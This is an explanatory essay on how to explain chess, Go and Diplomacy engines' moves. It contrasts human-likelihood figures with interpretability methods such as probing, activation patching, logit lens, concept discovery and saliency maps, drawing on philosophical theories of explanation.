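According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the modern debate starts from a model that Carl Hempel stated most influentially. Hempel held that an explanation is an argument showing that the event "was to be expected". In one of his examples, quoted in Salmon's *Statistical Explanation* (1971), John Jones was almost certain to recover quickly from a streptococcus infection because he was given penicillin and almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin. The premises of such an argument must be true, include a general law (which may be statistical), take all the relevant evidence into account, and make the conclusion highly probable.

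An argument of this form about move 37 would run:

- Humans in this position play the move once in 10,000 times.
- AlphaGo was in this position.
- Therefore AlphaGo was almost certain to play the move.

The premises support the opposite conclusion. The argument would fail even if the figure were high. If the engine had played A, the move that 96% of people choose, the law would still be about people and would not account for the relevant fact that the player is a machine that searches. A better law would be that this engine nearly always plays its most visited move. Since B received 81% of the visits, this law would lead us to expect B, but it wouldn't explain why the search favoured B.

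The two probabilities also measure different things. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Salmon describes Hempel's probability as epistemic, meaning that it measures how strongly the premises support the conclusion. The human-likelihood figure estimates how often people make a given move, so it could appear in a premise but could not measure that support.

### Salmon: making a difference to the probability

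Salmon rejected Hempel's principle because some arguments make an event highly probable without explaining it. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, but they also do so without it. A man who takes his wife's birth control pills is certain to avoid pregnancy, but not because of the pills. Salmon first corrects the principle by requiring the explanatory facts to make the event substantially more probable than it was before. He considers this a useful starting point but not fully accurate, because he thinks the increase is usually a by-product of something more fundamental.

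This standard accommodates unusual moves better than Hempel's, because a fact that raises a move's probability from 0.01% to 5% makes a large difference even though the move remains unlikely. But the human-likelihood figure usually lowers the probability of the move it is meant to explain. Someone who knew nothing else might give each empty point a 0.3% chance of being AlphaGo's next move. If a strong engine plays one in 2,000 of the moves that a human move model rates near 1 in 10,000, learning the human-likelihood figure would lower the estimate for move 37 from 0.3% to 0.05%. Learning that a long search had rated the move well above all the others might raise the estimate to 95%.

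Suppose also that, once we know the search result, the estimate stays at 95% whether people play the move once in 10,000 times or once in ten. The human-likelihood figure is then irrelevant, like the vitamin C.

Before the evaluation is known, human probabilities help to predict a machine's choices, because people and machines are both looking for good moves. In the board game Diplomacy, for example, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and give orders to all their units at the same time. DORA is a Diplomacy program that learned only by playing against itself. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that DORA matched 29.1% of the orders that people gave. Each unit has 26 valid orders on average, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*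 (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), so random guessing would match roughly 4%. Human records could therefore help someone forecast DORA's orders, even though DORA did not learn from them.

### Woodward: changing only the human probability

James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003) is one of the main statements of the interventionist account, which separates causes from correlations like this one. Hitchcock and Knobe's *Cause and Norm* (2009) illustrates the idea with a supposed correlation between being beaten as a child and being violent as an adult. The correlation alone is enough to predict which children are more likely to become violent, but to know whether protecting children from beatings would prevent the violence, one has to know whether the beatings cause it.

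The corresponding test for a machine is to change only the probability that a human would make the move, and ask whether the machine's choice could change.

When Maia runs beside Stockfish, the probability Maia gives a move is not part of a causal explanation of why Stockfish chose it, though the figure may be accurate and interesting. Stockfish never receives Maia's output, so it would play the same move if Maia's 2% were replaced with 60%. The same is true whenever the figure comes from a separate model of human moves and the engine does not use it.

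AlphaGo's choice could change if the human probabilities changed, because its search took its prior from a policy network trained on human games. In the earlier example with two legal moves, people expected A, while B led to a better position but had a prior of 0.01%. The table shows what happens when only the human probabilities change.

| Human probability of B | Visits before the first look at B | Move played after 50,000 visits | Move played after 200,000 visits |
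|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 120 | B | B |
| 0.01% | about 58,300 | A | B |
| 0.001% | about 4.2 million | A | A |

The human probability is therefore a cause of the choice, but a low value counts against the move. AlphaGo played move 37 because of what its search found, despite its estimate that a human would be very unlikely to play it. The rarity of such moves among people does not explain why AlphaGo chose it.

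Only the probability inside the program could have influenced the move. If someone at DeepMind calculated "one in ten thousand" after the game with a different network, that figure had no influence. A new estimate from KataGo's human network would have had none either, even if it described Go players more accurately than AlphaGo's did.

AlphaGo became weaker when DeepMind replaced its human-trained prior with one from the stronger self-play policy. This is good evidence that the human probabilities affected AlphaGo's play in general, but it does not show whether a different probability would have changed move 37. Human games also influenced AlphaGo in other ways, so the human probability of one move reflects only a small part of their influence. Silver and colleagues trained the policy for its fast playouts on 8 million positions from another Go server, Tygem, and the value network learned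 from games played by a policy that had started as a copy of the human-trained one.

### piKL: a search that stays close to human play

In some programs, the designers want human probabilities to affect the final choice. Bakhtin and colleagues explain why this can help in games that involve cooperation. A program that only plays against itself may settle on conventions that no human partner shares, just as programs that invented their own language from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English. For Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues developed a method called piKL, which rewards a policy π for its expected result and penalises it for departing from a human move model τ, known as the *anchor policy*. The program tries to maximise

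Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a)).

Q(a) is the evaluation of action a. The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π moves away from τ. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. If the evaluations are held fixed, the best policy satisfies log π(a) = log τ(a) + Q(a)/λ + a constant, or equivalently

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

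The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the program must then rescale the results to add up to 1. The working algorithm repeats the calculation many times with an extra temperature that shrinks towards zero, and the formula above describes the limit. In Diplomacy, the evaluations also change between repetitions because they depend on what the other players are likely to do.

Suppose that move B has an evaluation of 0.6 and a human probability of 0.01, while move A has an evaluation of 0.5 and a human probability of 0.5. The remaining moves lose the game, and their evaluations are so low that the program almost never picks them. The ratio between the two good moves is then

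π(B)/π(A) = (0.01/0.5) · exp((0.6 − 0.5)/λ) = 0.02 · exp(0.1/λ).

With λ = 0.01, the exponential is about 22,000, and the program plays B about 99.8% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the exponential is 2.72, and it plays B about 5% of the time. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.026.

The intervention test gives a clear result here. In the next table, the human probability of B changes, and the probabilities of the losing moves change to compensate, so that A stays at 50%.

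| Human probability of B | Chance that the program plays B, λ = 0.01 | Chance that the program plays B, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 81.5% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 5.2% |
| 25% | 99.99% | 57.6% |

Halving a move's human probability, which adds one bit of surprisal, has the same effect as lowering its evaluation by λ ln 2. That is about 0.07 when λ is 0.1 and 0.007 when λ is 0.01. A low human probability still counts against the move, as it did in AlphaGo.

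A high probability that a human would make a move can explain why the program chose it. With λ = 0.1, the program usually plays A although it rates B higher. If people played the two moves equally often, the program would play B about 73% of the time. "Because people usually play A here" is therefore a correct causal explanation of the program's preference for A.

### How well human-regularised search works

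Jacob and colleagues point out that the search used in AlphaGo balances evaluation against the prior in a similar way. The constant c in its selection rule plays much the same role as λ, and a larger c keeps the search closer to the prior. They added a search of 50 playouts per move to three Maia models and to a Go network trained on professional games. They then measured how often the top move matched the human's.

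| Players predicted | Without search | Best setting of c | Smallest c tested (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that search made Maia's predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues used the same models with different search settings and found that search improved the predictions. The improvement was largest for the strongest players, which fits the idea that they plan further ahead. With some of the settings that improved predictions, the network also won more than 90% of games against the same network without search.

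In Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted people's orders in 226 human games kept out of training about as well as the imitation policy it was anchored to. It also scored 1.4 times as much as that policy in games against six copies of the policy. With λ = 0.001, piKL beat search without the penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy. Staying slightly closer to human play made the program both stronger and more predictable, at least against opponents that imitated people.

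Bakhtin and colleagues then used a version of piKL to train a program called Diplodocus, and entered two variants in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The Diplodocus variants averaged 27% and 26% of the score, compared with 13% for DORA and 14.3% for an equal share. They ranked first and third by rating among everyone who had played at least five games. Each average has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

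Human probabilities affect Diplodocus mainly through its predictions of other players. It models everyone with a range of values of λ, from 0.0001 to 0.1, but chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001 after the first turn. At that setting, an action that people choose 50 times less often than another needs an evaluation only 0.0004 higher to offset the difference. The other players' likely actions matter far more, because they determine how good each of Diplodocus's own actions is. An explanation of why Diplodocus supported a neighbour's attack might need the probability that a human neighbour would attack, but the probability that a human would have given the support would add little.

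Human probabilities can also determine which actions a program considers. Before searching, Jacob and colleagues' program takes up to 30 of the most likely actions for each player from a network trained on human games. An action that people choose once in 10,000 times will often be missing from this list, and then the program can't play it, whatever the value of λ. Raising the action's human probability to one in ten could change the program's choice just by putting the action on the list.

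Researchers have used piKL in other settings where a program has to work with people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies it to the card game Hanabi, and keeps the same human-trained anchor throughout training so that the program does not drift away from human conventions. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) introduced Cicero, which plays the full version of Diplomacy, where players negotiate in ordinary language. According to Meta AI, which built it, Cicero first uses the conversation so far to predict what everyone will do, and piKL then looks for better policies that stay close to those predictions. Cicero's human probabilities therefore describe a very narrow reference class, players who have just had a particular conversation.

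### Machamer, Darden and Craver: describing the mechanism

Even in piKL, someone can know that a human probability made a difference without knowing how the program works. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". The rest of the definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, is that the changes lead from starting conditions to finishing conditions.

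For AlphaGo, the starting condition is a position and the finishing condition is a chosen move. The entities include the policy network, the value network, the fast playout policy and the search tree. Their activities include assigning priors, evaluating positions and updating visit counts. Their organisation also matters, because each evaluation changes which line the search follows next.

If the human-likelihood figure came from AlphaGo's own network, it is one quantity from near the beginning of this process. It does not explain how a move with a tiny prior became the most visited one. Wired's account of what Silver saw in the control room comes closer to a mechanistic explanation because it includes both the low estimate and the search that led AlphaGo to choose the move anyway. A fuller explanation would include the lines of play that the search examined and what the value network responded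 to in the resulting positions. Finding out what the value network responded to would require experiments on its internals.

According to the encyclopedia, supporters of mechanistic explanation have generally avoided strict conditions for what counts as a mechanism, so a mechanistic explanation of a move does not need a fixed amount of detail. But a probability from an outside model such as Maia would not qualify even if very little detail were required, because that model did not choose the move.

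### Explaining why the move surprised people

The best defence of the human-likelihood figure is that people who ask "why?" are often not asking for a full list of causes. According to research summarised in *Explainable AI* (2017) and surveyed at length in Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), why-questions have the form "Why P rather than Q?". P is what happened, and Q, the *foil*, is what the questioner expected instead. This can be easier to answer than "Why P?", because the answer only has to cover the difference between the two cases.

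Spectators seldom say which foil they have in mind, but a human move model can help identify it. In the invented position, the most likely foil is A, because 96% of people would have played it. Someone can then use the engine's analysis to explain why it chose B over A, by comparing its evaluations (56% for B and 52% for A) and showing the line of play in which A turns out worse. For this purpose, the 96% for A is more useful than the 2% for B, which does not identify a foil.

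Hitchcock and Knobe's work on norms helps explain why rare moves attract such questions. They argue that when something abnormal happens, people tend to imagine a more normal event in its place, and that this affects what people call a cause. In an experiment they describe, a receptionist runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant have each taken one. Assistants are allowed to take pens, but professors are not. Each participant rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with either the statement that the professor caused the problem or the statement that the assistant did. The average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant, although the receptionist would have had a pen if either had not taken one.

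Something similar may have happened with move 37. AlphaGo's win depended on many of its moves, but the unusual one became famous as the move that won the game. In *Norms in Actual Causation*, McDonald (2024) questions whether experiments like the one with the pens support the theory that causation itself depends on norms, and argues that the results are better explained without it. On either view, a move's rarity can draw attention to it without making it more important to the result.

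Hitchcock and Knobe distinguish *statistical norms*, which concern what usually happens, from *prescriptive norms*, which concern what ought to happen. They think people combine the two into a single sense of what is normal. In the beginners' trap in chess, moving the knight to f6 is statistically normal but breaks the rule that a player should first deal with a threat of checkmate. Move 37 departed from both kinds of norm, since players rarely make a shoulder hit on the fifth line and their teachers tell them not to. The human-likelihood figure of 1 in 10,000 measures only the departure from the statistical norm. If a spectator is puzzled because move 37 broke a rule, the figure does not explain why the rule did not apply in that position.

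We can therefore use the figure to explain why the move surprised us, which is a reasonable thing to ask. But that explanation describes the audience's expectations and leaves out the machine's reasons for the move. The figure for B is 2% whether the machine found a strong continuation after a long search, drew the move at random, or misjudged the position because of a programming error.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

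Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Their example is a language program with an added component that learns to write explanations from ones written by people. Its explanations may sound right, because it was trained to make them sound right, but nothing ensures that they match how the program made its decision. They warn that where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst possible outcome.

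An estimate of how likely a human would be to make a move is, by itself, a claim about people, and it can be accurate or inaccurate. Faithfulness becomes a question only when someone offers the estimate as the reason for the machine's choice. "AlphaGo's model of human play gave this move 1 in 10,000, and the search chose it anyway" is faithful, though incomplete, provided that the number came from AlphaGo's own network. "AlphaGo chose this move because no human would think of it" is unfaithful, even if the number is accurate.

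In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility should be seen as an incentive of the explainer, and that pursuing it in explanations of AI is an ethical issue. DeepMind had such an incentive in March 2016, when Hassabis used the probability to show how original the move was. That is a reason to ask what the probability measured before accepting it as an explanation, though it does not make the probability wrong.

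A high probability may lead a listener to assume that an engine chose a move for the same reasons a person would. Suppose 96% of people would recapture a pawn, most of them to win it back. The engine may have given no weight to the pawn and recaptured because of an endgame 20 moves later. DORA gave many of the same orders as people without having learned from any of them, so a match between actions is weak evidence of a match between reasons. Likewise, in chess experiments by Jacob and colleagues, the version of Maia for players rated 1900 matched nearly the same share of human moves whether or not it used search to look ahead.

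Even when a human probability did cause the program's choice, the program may not share the human reasons for the move. The piKL program with λ = 0.1 plays A largely because people do, but the anchor policy only estimates how often people choose each move. If people play A out of habit, or because they have misjudged B, the program will still play A.

Assuming that an engine chose a move for the same reason a human would can lead to wrong predictions. In another position, recapturing might win back the pawn but lose the endgame. Someone who thought the engine had recaptured to win back a pawn, as a human would, would expect it to recapture again, but the engine would play something else.

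## What do explanations from inside the machine show about its moves?

Researchers have to study the engine itself to find out whether it recaptured a pawn to win it back or to reach a better endgame. Several groups have done this with AlphaZero and Leela, mostly by examining the neural network that evaluates positions and suggests moves. The network processes a position in a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called *activations*, and the final activations determine the output. Researchers can read these activations, or they can change the activations or the board and see how the output changes.

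### Probing for human concepts

AlphaZero did not learn from human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether its network contained human chess ideas anyway. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For example, a function might return 1 if a player has both bishops and 0 otherwise, or score the safety of a king. They took many of these functions from Stockfish 8's evaluation and wrote 116 others themselves.

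A *probe* is a small model that tries to predict the value of a concept from a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues used the linear formula

predicted value = w · z + b,

where z is the list of 16,384 activations after one layer, w contains a weight for each activation, and b is a constant. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. A penalty on the weights made the probe rely on only a few activations. For yes-or-no concepts, they converted the result into a probability.

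For concepts with many possible values, they scored the probe by

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Fitting a probe does not change AlphaZero's network. If the same kind of probe scores higher at a later layer or later in training, the information has become easier to read from the activations.

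Many concepts became easier for the probes to recover starting at about step 32,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps, when its choice of openings was also changing quickly. For Stockfish's total score, r² began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, was above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards by 64,000 steps, and levelled off at about 128,000 steps. A second training run gave very similar results. The probes could not recover every concept, and those involving pawns were often difficult to recover.

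Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and their accuracy rose throughout the network. Because the checkmating move has not yet been played, McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead. If an engine's puzzling move prevents a checkmate, a probe can help show whether the network represented the threat, which the likelihood of a human playing the move cannot show.

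### Why finding a concept does not show that the network uses it

A probe may succeed by detecting something in the activations that usually accompanies the concept, rather than the concept itself. If kings are usually safer once the queens have left the board, a probe for king safety could score well by detecting whether the queens are still there. Testing the probe on new positions would not reveal the problem if the association held there too.

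Even if the network does contain the concept, the concept may not affect its choice of move. The probes for threats were most accurate at an early layer and much less accurate at later layers. The network may have used the information and then discarded it, or converted it into a form that a linear probe cannot read. The probes' accuracy does not distinguish between these possibilities.

McGrath and colleagues also used concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. Early in training, material (the value of each side's pieces) was the best predictor. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important only later. These results show a correlation between concepts and one of the network's outputs.

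To find out whether a concept affects the output, a researcher would have to change that concept and nothing else. This is often impossible on a chess board. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that the opponent can capture but that also shields her king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so two concepts would change at once. Researchers can change the network's activations instead, but the altered activations may be unlike any it normally produces, which makes its response hard to interpret.

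A probe's mistakes can be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at positions where a probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's score. In all 12 extreme cases in which the probe favoured White too much, White could take Black's queen. Most were probably halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function does not need to allow for the capture, because Stockfish's search will continue until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so accounting for the next capture is more useful in its network.

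### Changing what the network holds about one square

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) changed activations directly. They wanted to know whether Leela's policy network had learned to consider future moves by itself, so they ran it without tree search. The network has 15 layers and a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter one square's activations and leave those of the other 63 alone.

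In one puzzle, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, which forces Black to take it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network's choice depended on the rook move with a method called *activation patching*:

1. They ran the network on the puzzle and recorded the probability it gave to the knight move.
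2. They made a small change to the board, in this case on the square h6, and recorded the network's activations for the altered position.
3. They ran the network on the original puzzle again. At one layer, they replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered position.
4. They let the network finish its calculation and measured how much less it favoured the knight move.

They repeated this for each square and layer. The change to the board had to matter to a player who looks ahead but not to one who relies on simple rules of thumb. To find such changes automatically, they made many random changes and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network.

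In the early layers, replacing the activations for h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the two boards differed there. In the late layers, the largest effect came from g6, where the knight would land. This is also expected, because the network calculates a move's score from its final activations for the squares where the move starts and ends. But in the middle layers, the largest effect came from h4, which the rook would not reach until White's next turn. The two boards were identical on h4, so the network must have computed something about that square from the rest of the position.

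The same pattern appeared across 22,500 puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect as a fall in the *log odds* of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. At layer 10, replacing the activations for the square of the player's next move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the most important other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

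They also found one way this information reached the first move. *Attention* weights determine how much information each square takes from every other. One weight in the twelfth layer often connected the square of the player's next move with the square of the first move. Setting this one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. A probe could identify the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

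Unlike the human-likelihood figure for the knight move, these experiments can show whether the network chose the move because of what would happen next. If the network had favoured it only because knights often do well near an enemy king, changing the network's internal representation of h4 should have made little difference.

The experiments covered an unusual selection of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept only those that Leela solved and the weaker network did not, about 2.5% of the total. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the player had sacrificed a piece there. The evidence of looking ahead was weaker in puzzles without this feature. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they do not fully explain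 how it does so.

### Longer plans and alternative moves

Jenner and colleagues had studied one line of play at a time. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied their methods to longer lines and to positions with two good moves. He found signs that Leela's network represents the fifth and seventh moves of a line as well as the third, counting each player's turn as one move. The evidence is weaker for later moves, and a probe for the seventh move was not very accurate, though it did better than one on a random network.

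The mechanism also depended on the type of position. The attention unit that Jenner and colleagues identified was more important when the line ended in checkmate, while another unit in the same layer was more active when the line did not. In some groups of puzzles, no single attention unit had a strong effect. A correct explanation of one of Leela's sacrifices may therefore not apply to another.

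To study how the network chooses between alternative moves, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of about half. When he disrupted its information about a later move in one line, the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that it compared the consequences of both. If someone asks why an engine played B rather than A, this kind of test is more useful than knowing that 96% of people would have played A, because it checks whether the later moves in each line affected the choice.

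In Cruz's experiments, probes could read the opponent's replies from the network's activations, but activation patching gave no clear evidence that the network used this information to choose its move. Patching may have missed an effect spread over many parts of the network. Cruz also accepts that his experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### When the network finds a move and rejects it

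A network may calculate the right move and still choose another. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports many such cases in the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. The paper uses the *logit lens*, a technique that passes the activations from an intermediate layer straight to the part of the network that chooses moves. The result is the move the network would have made if its calculation had stopped at that layer.

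In some puzzles, the correct move was the network's first choice at an intermediate layer but not at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They collected 8,648, using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, who had looked only at puzzles the network solved. In 87.3% of these puzzles, the correct line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one, which neither captures nor gives check. Almost half of the correct lines ended in checkmate.

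Looking ahead still worked in these positions. In one puzzle with a checkmate in two moves, the network gave the correct move a final probability of 5.8%. When Sandmann and colleagues zeroed the attention weight that carries information back from the player's next move, the probability fell to 1.0%. The network was still using what it had worked out about the checkmate, but something else outweighed it.

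Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer cautious play. They calculated which change in the activations would make it give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations in the opposite direction at a late layer. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the most effective strength of push, it solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before. In the collection of forgotten puzzles, it now found 71.7% of the correct moves. Pushing the activations in random directions helped much less.

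This is good evidence that caution contributes to the problem, though perhaps not that it is the whole cause. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer, so the change did more than restore moves the network had found and rejected. A more aggressive network should also do better on these puzzles because they so often require a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues do not describe exactly how the network implements its preference for caution.

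Finding a mechanism is therefore not enough to predict the network's choice. The explanation "The network saw the checkmate" could be true whether or not the network played the checkmating line.

The engine's choice can also differ from the network's. When Sandmann and colleagues added the tree search that Leela uses to generate its training games, the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. A full explanation of Leela's move in such a position must include both the network's low prior and the search that overcame it, as with AlphaGo's move 37. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all traced causes mainly within the network.

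### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probing starts with a concept people already have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead looked for concepts in AlphaZero that strong players might not know. The final version appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2025 as *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

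The method compares the line that AlphaZero's search selects with weaker lines it rejected. An optimisation program looks for a direction in the network's activations, called a *concept vector*, that separates the selected line from the others. At this stage the concept has no name, and it may not correspond to anything a person could learn.

Schut and colleagues therefore filtered the vectors in two ways. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training another network on examples of it and checking whether that network then chose AlphaZero's moves in new examples. They tested whether it was novel by comparing how well it fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games and in human games. They also strengthened concept vectors inside AlphaZero's network to check that this affected its play. An ordinary probe does not test whether the network uses a concept.

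Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied examples with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. AlphaZero's choice counted as the correct answer.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
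| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These scores are from the 2023 version. All four players improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles across the three stages. The percentages are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If those were the test sizes, the fourth player improved by one puzzle, from 6 correct answers to 7.

On the same assumption, the group's total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. A rise that large would be fairly unlikely by chance if the two sets of puzzles were equally difficult. But it depends heavily on the first grandmaster's results. The other three rose from 13 out of 40 to 19, which could easily be luck.

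The study also had no control group. The players may have improved because the later puzzles were easier, or because they had become used to looking for strange moves. A control group could have studied the same number of positions with ordinary commentary or with examples of unrelated concepts. The scores are encouraging, but they do not establish how much the concepts themselves helped.

Schut and colleagues tested what people could do after seeing the explanation. A successful concept would help a player find other moves that share the same idea, whereas a human-likelihood figure concerns only one move. But the examples do not necessarily put the idea into words, and two players could improve after learning different lessons from the same positions.

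### Highlighting the pieces that matter

A *saliency map* colours the parts of an input according to how much they affect a program's output. On a chess board, it might highlight a pinned knight and an exposed king. One way to make such a map is to remove a piece, run the program on the altered position, and measure how much the output changes.

Removing a queen nearly always changes a position's evaluation a lot, whether or not the queen has anything to do with the chosen move, so measuring that change alone would highlight the wrong pieces. *Explain Your Move* (2019), by Puri and colleagues, introduced a method called SARFA to avoid this. It gives a piece a high score if removing it has a *specific* effect, which makes the chosen move less attractive compared with the alternatives. The effect must also be *relevant* to that move, so a piece gets less weight if removing it mainly changes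 how the program ranks the other moves.

The method can therefore produce a different map for each candidate move in a position. If someone asks why an engine played B rather than A, the maps for the two moves might highlight different pieces. The human-likelihood figures, 2% and 96%, would not show where on the board the difference lies.

Puri and colleagues also tested the maps on people. According to McGrath and colleagues, players rated between 1600 and 2000 solved chess puzzles with maps from different methods, and the method significantly affected both their accuracy and the time they took. This is evidence that a good map can direct a player's attention to useful parts of the board, but a map could do that without correctly explaining why the engine chose the move.

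Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, raised a broader objection. They reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain game-playing programs and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. A person sees a bright area, thinks of a reason it might matter, and presents that reason as the program's. Atrey and colleagues propose testing such claims with counterfactuals, changing the game in a way that should alter the program's behaviour if the explanation is right. After testing three types of map this way in Atari games, they concluded that the maps are best used for exploration.

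The objection applies to chess even though SARFA already changes the board. Suppose that removing a black bishop makes Leela much less likely to play a knight sacrifice. The bishop's presence then affects the choice, but there could be several reasons why. The bishop may block the black king's escape, or removing it may give White a better move elsewhere. If the first explanation is right, Leela should still be likely to play the sacrifice when the bishop is replaced with a black pawn that blocks the same square. If the second is right, the better move should appear when only the bishop is removed, and adding the pawn may not make the sacrifice likely again. The map alone can't show which explanation is right, because it would highlight the bishop in both cases.

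In further tests, as with the pinned queen, a single change on the board would still have several consequences, so a researcher would need more than one altered position to rule out other explanations.

### One architecture for engines and human move models

The networks in these studies choose strong moves, while estimates of how likely a human is to make a move usually come from a different kind of network. Monroe and colleagues used the same design, Chessformer, for both kinds: Maia-3, which predicts human moves, and a larger network, Leela-CF, which they trained to reproduce the choices of Leela's search. In the full Leela engine, the design added more than 100 rating points compared with an earlier type of network, and Leela won several computer tournaments that included Stockfish.

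Like the network that Jenner and colleagues studied, Chessformer gives each square its own activations. Its attention weights depend on the sum of two parts. Ordinary attention compares the activations of two squares. Geometric Attention Bias comes from a compressed summary of the whole board and can represent how pieces move. In one example, the network gathers information for a white rook on c1. Ordinary attention highlights the important pieces, the geometric part highlights squares that a rook could reach, and their sum singles out a pinned black knight on c5.

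Monroe and colleagues ran Maia-3 on 30,000 positions from online games to see whether the two parts generally divide the work this way. They measured how similar each part's pattern was for the same square across different positions and for different squares within the same position.

| Average correlation | Geometric part | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Same square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
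| Different squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The geometric part depends mostly on which square is receiving information, while ordinary attention depends mostly on the position. The geometric part can still change with the position. In one attention unit of Leela-CF, it covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game but concentrates on king moves near the end, when kings become more active.

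In an analysis they call preliminary, Monroe and colleagues interpreted Maia-3's 8,192 features, which include some for forks and pins, by looking at the positions that activate each one most strongly. Some features made little sense until the researchers could see which squares activated them. Identifying the squares is more precise than using a probe that reads the whole board at once, but it is still mainly evidence of what the network contains. Testing whether a pin feature affects a move would require suppressing the feature and checking whether the move's probability changes.

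The shared design could help explain why an engine and people disagree. Suppose Leela-CF favours move B because of a pin, but Maia-3 puts the chance of a human playing B at 2%. Researchers could look for the pin in both networks. They might find that Maia-3 doesn't represent the pin, or that it does but still predicts that people will play A. In the second case, a student who already knows about pins might need help judging when one matters.

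Such a comparison would take some care. The two networks learned separately, so their features would not match automatically. Maia-3 also models only what people play, so a feature for a pin would not mean that the players it imitates had noticed the pin.

### What each method costs

The methods differ in how much access they need to the engine and how much work they leave to people.

| Method | Access to the engine | Work for people | What it covers |
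|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | activations, and saved versions of the network to follow its training | defining concepts and checking for lookalikes | information present at a layer |
| Activation patching | activations that researchers can change | choosing suitable altered positions and interpreting the effects | some of the causes within the network |
| Concept extraction | activations and records of the search | studying examples, and teaching and testing players | an idea shared by several positions |
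| Saliency map | the engine's scores for altered positions | interpreting the map and testing the interpretation | pieces that affect the move |
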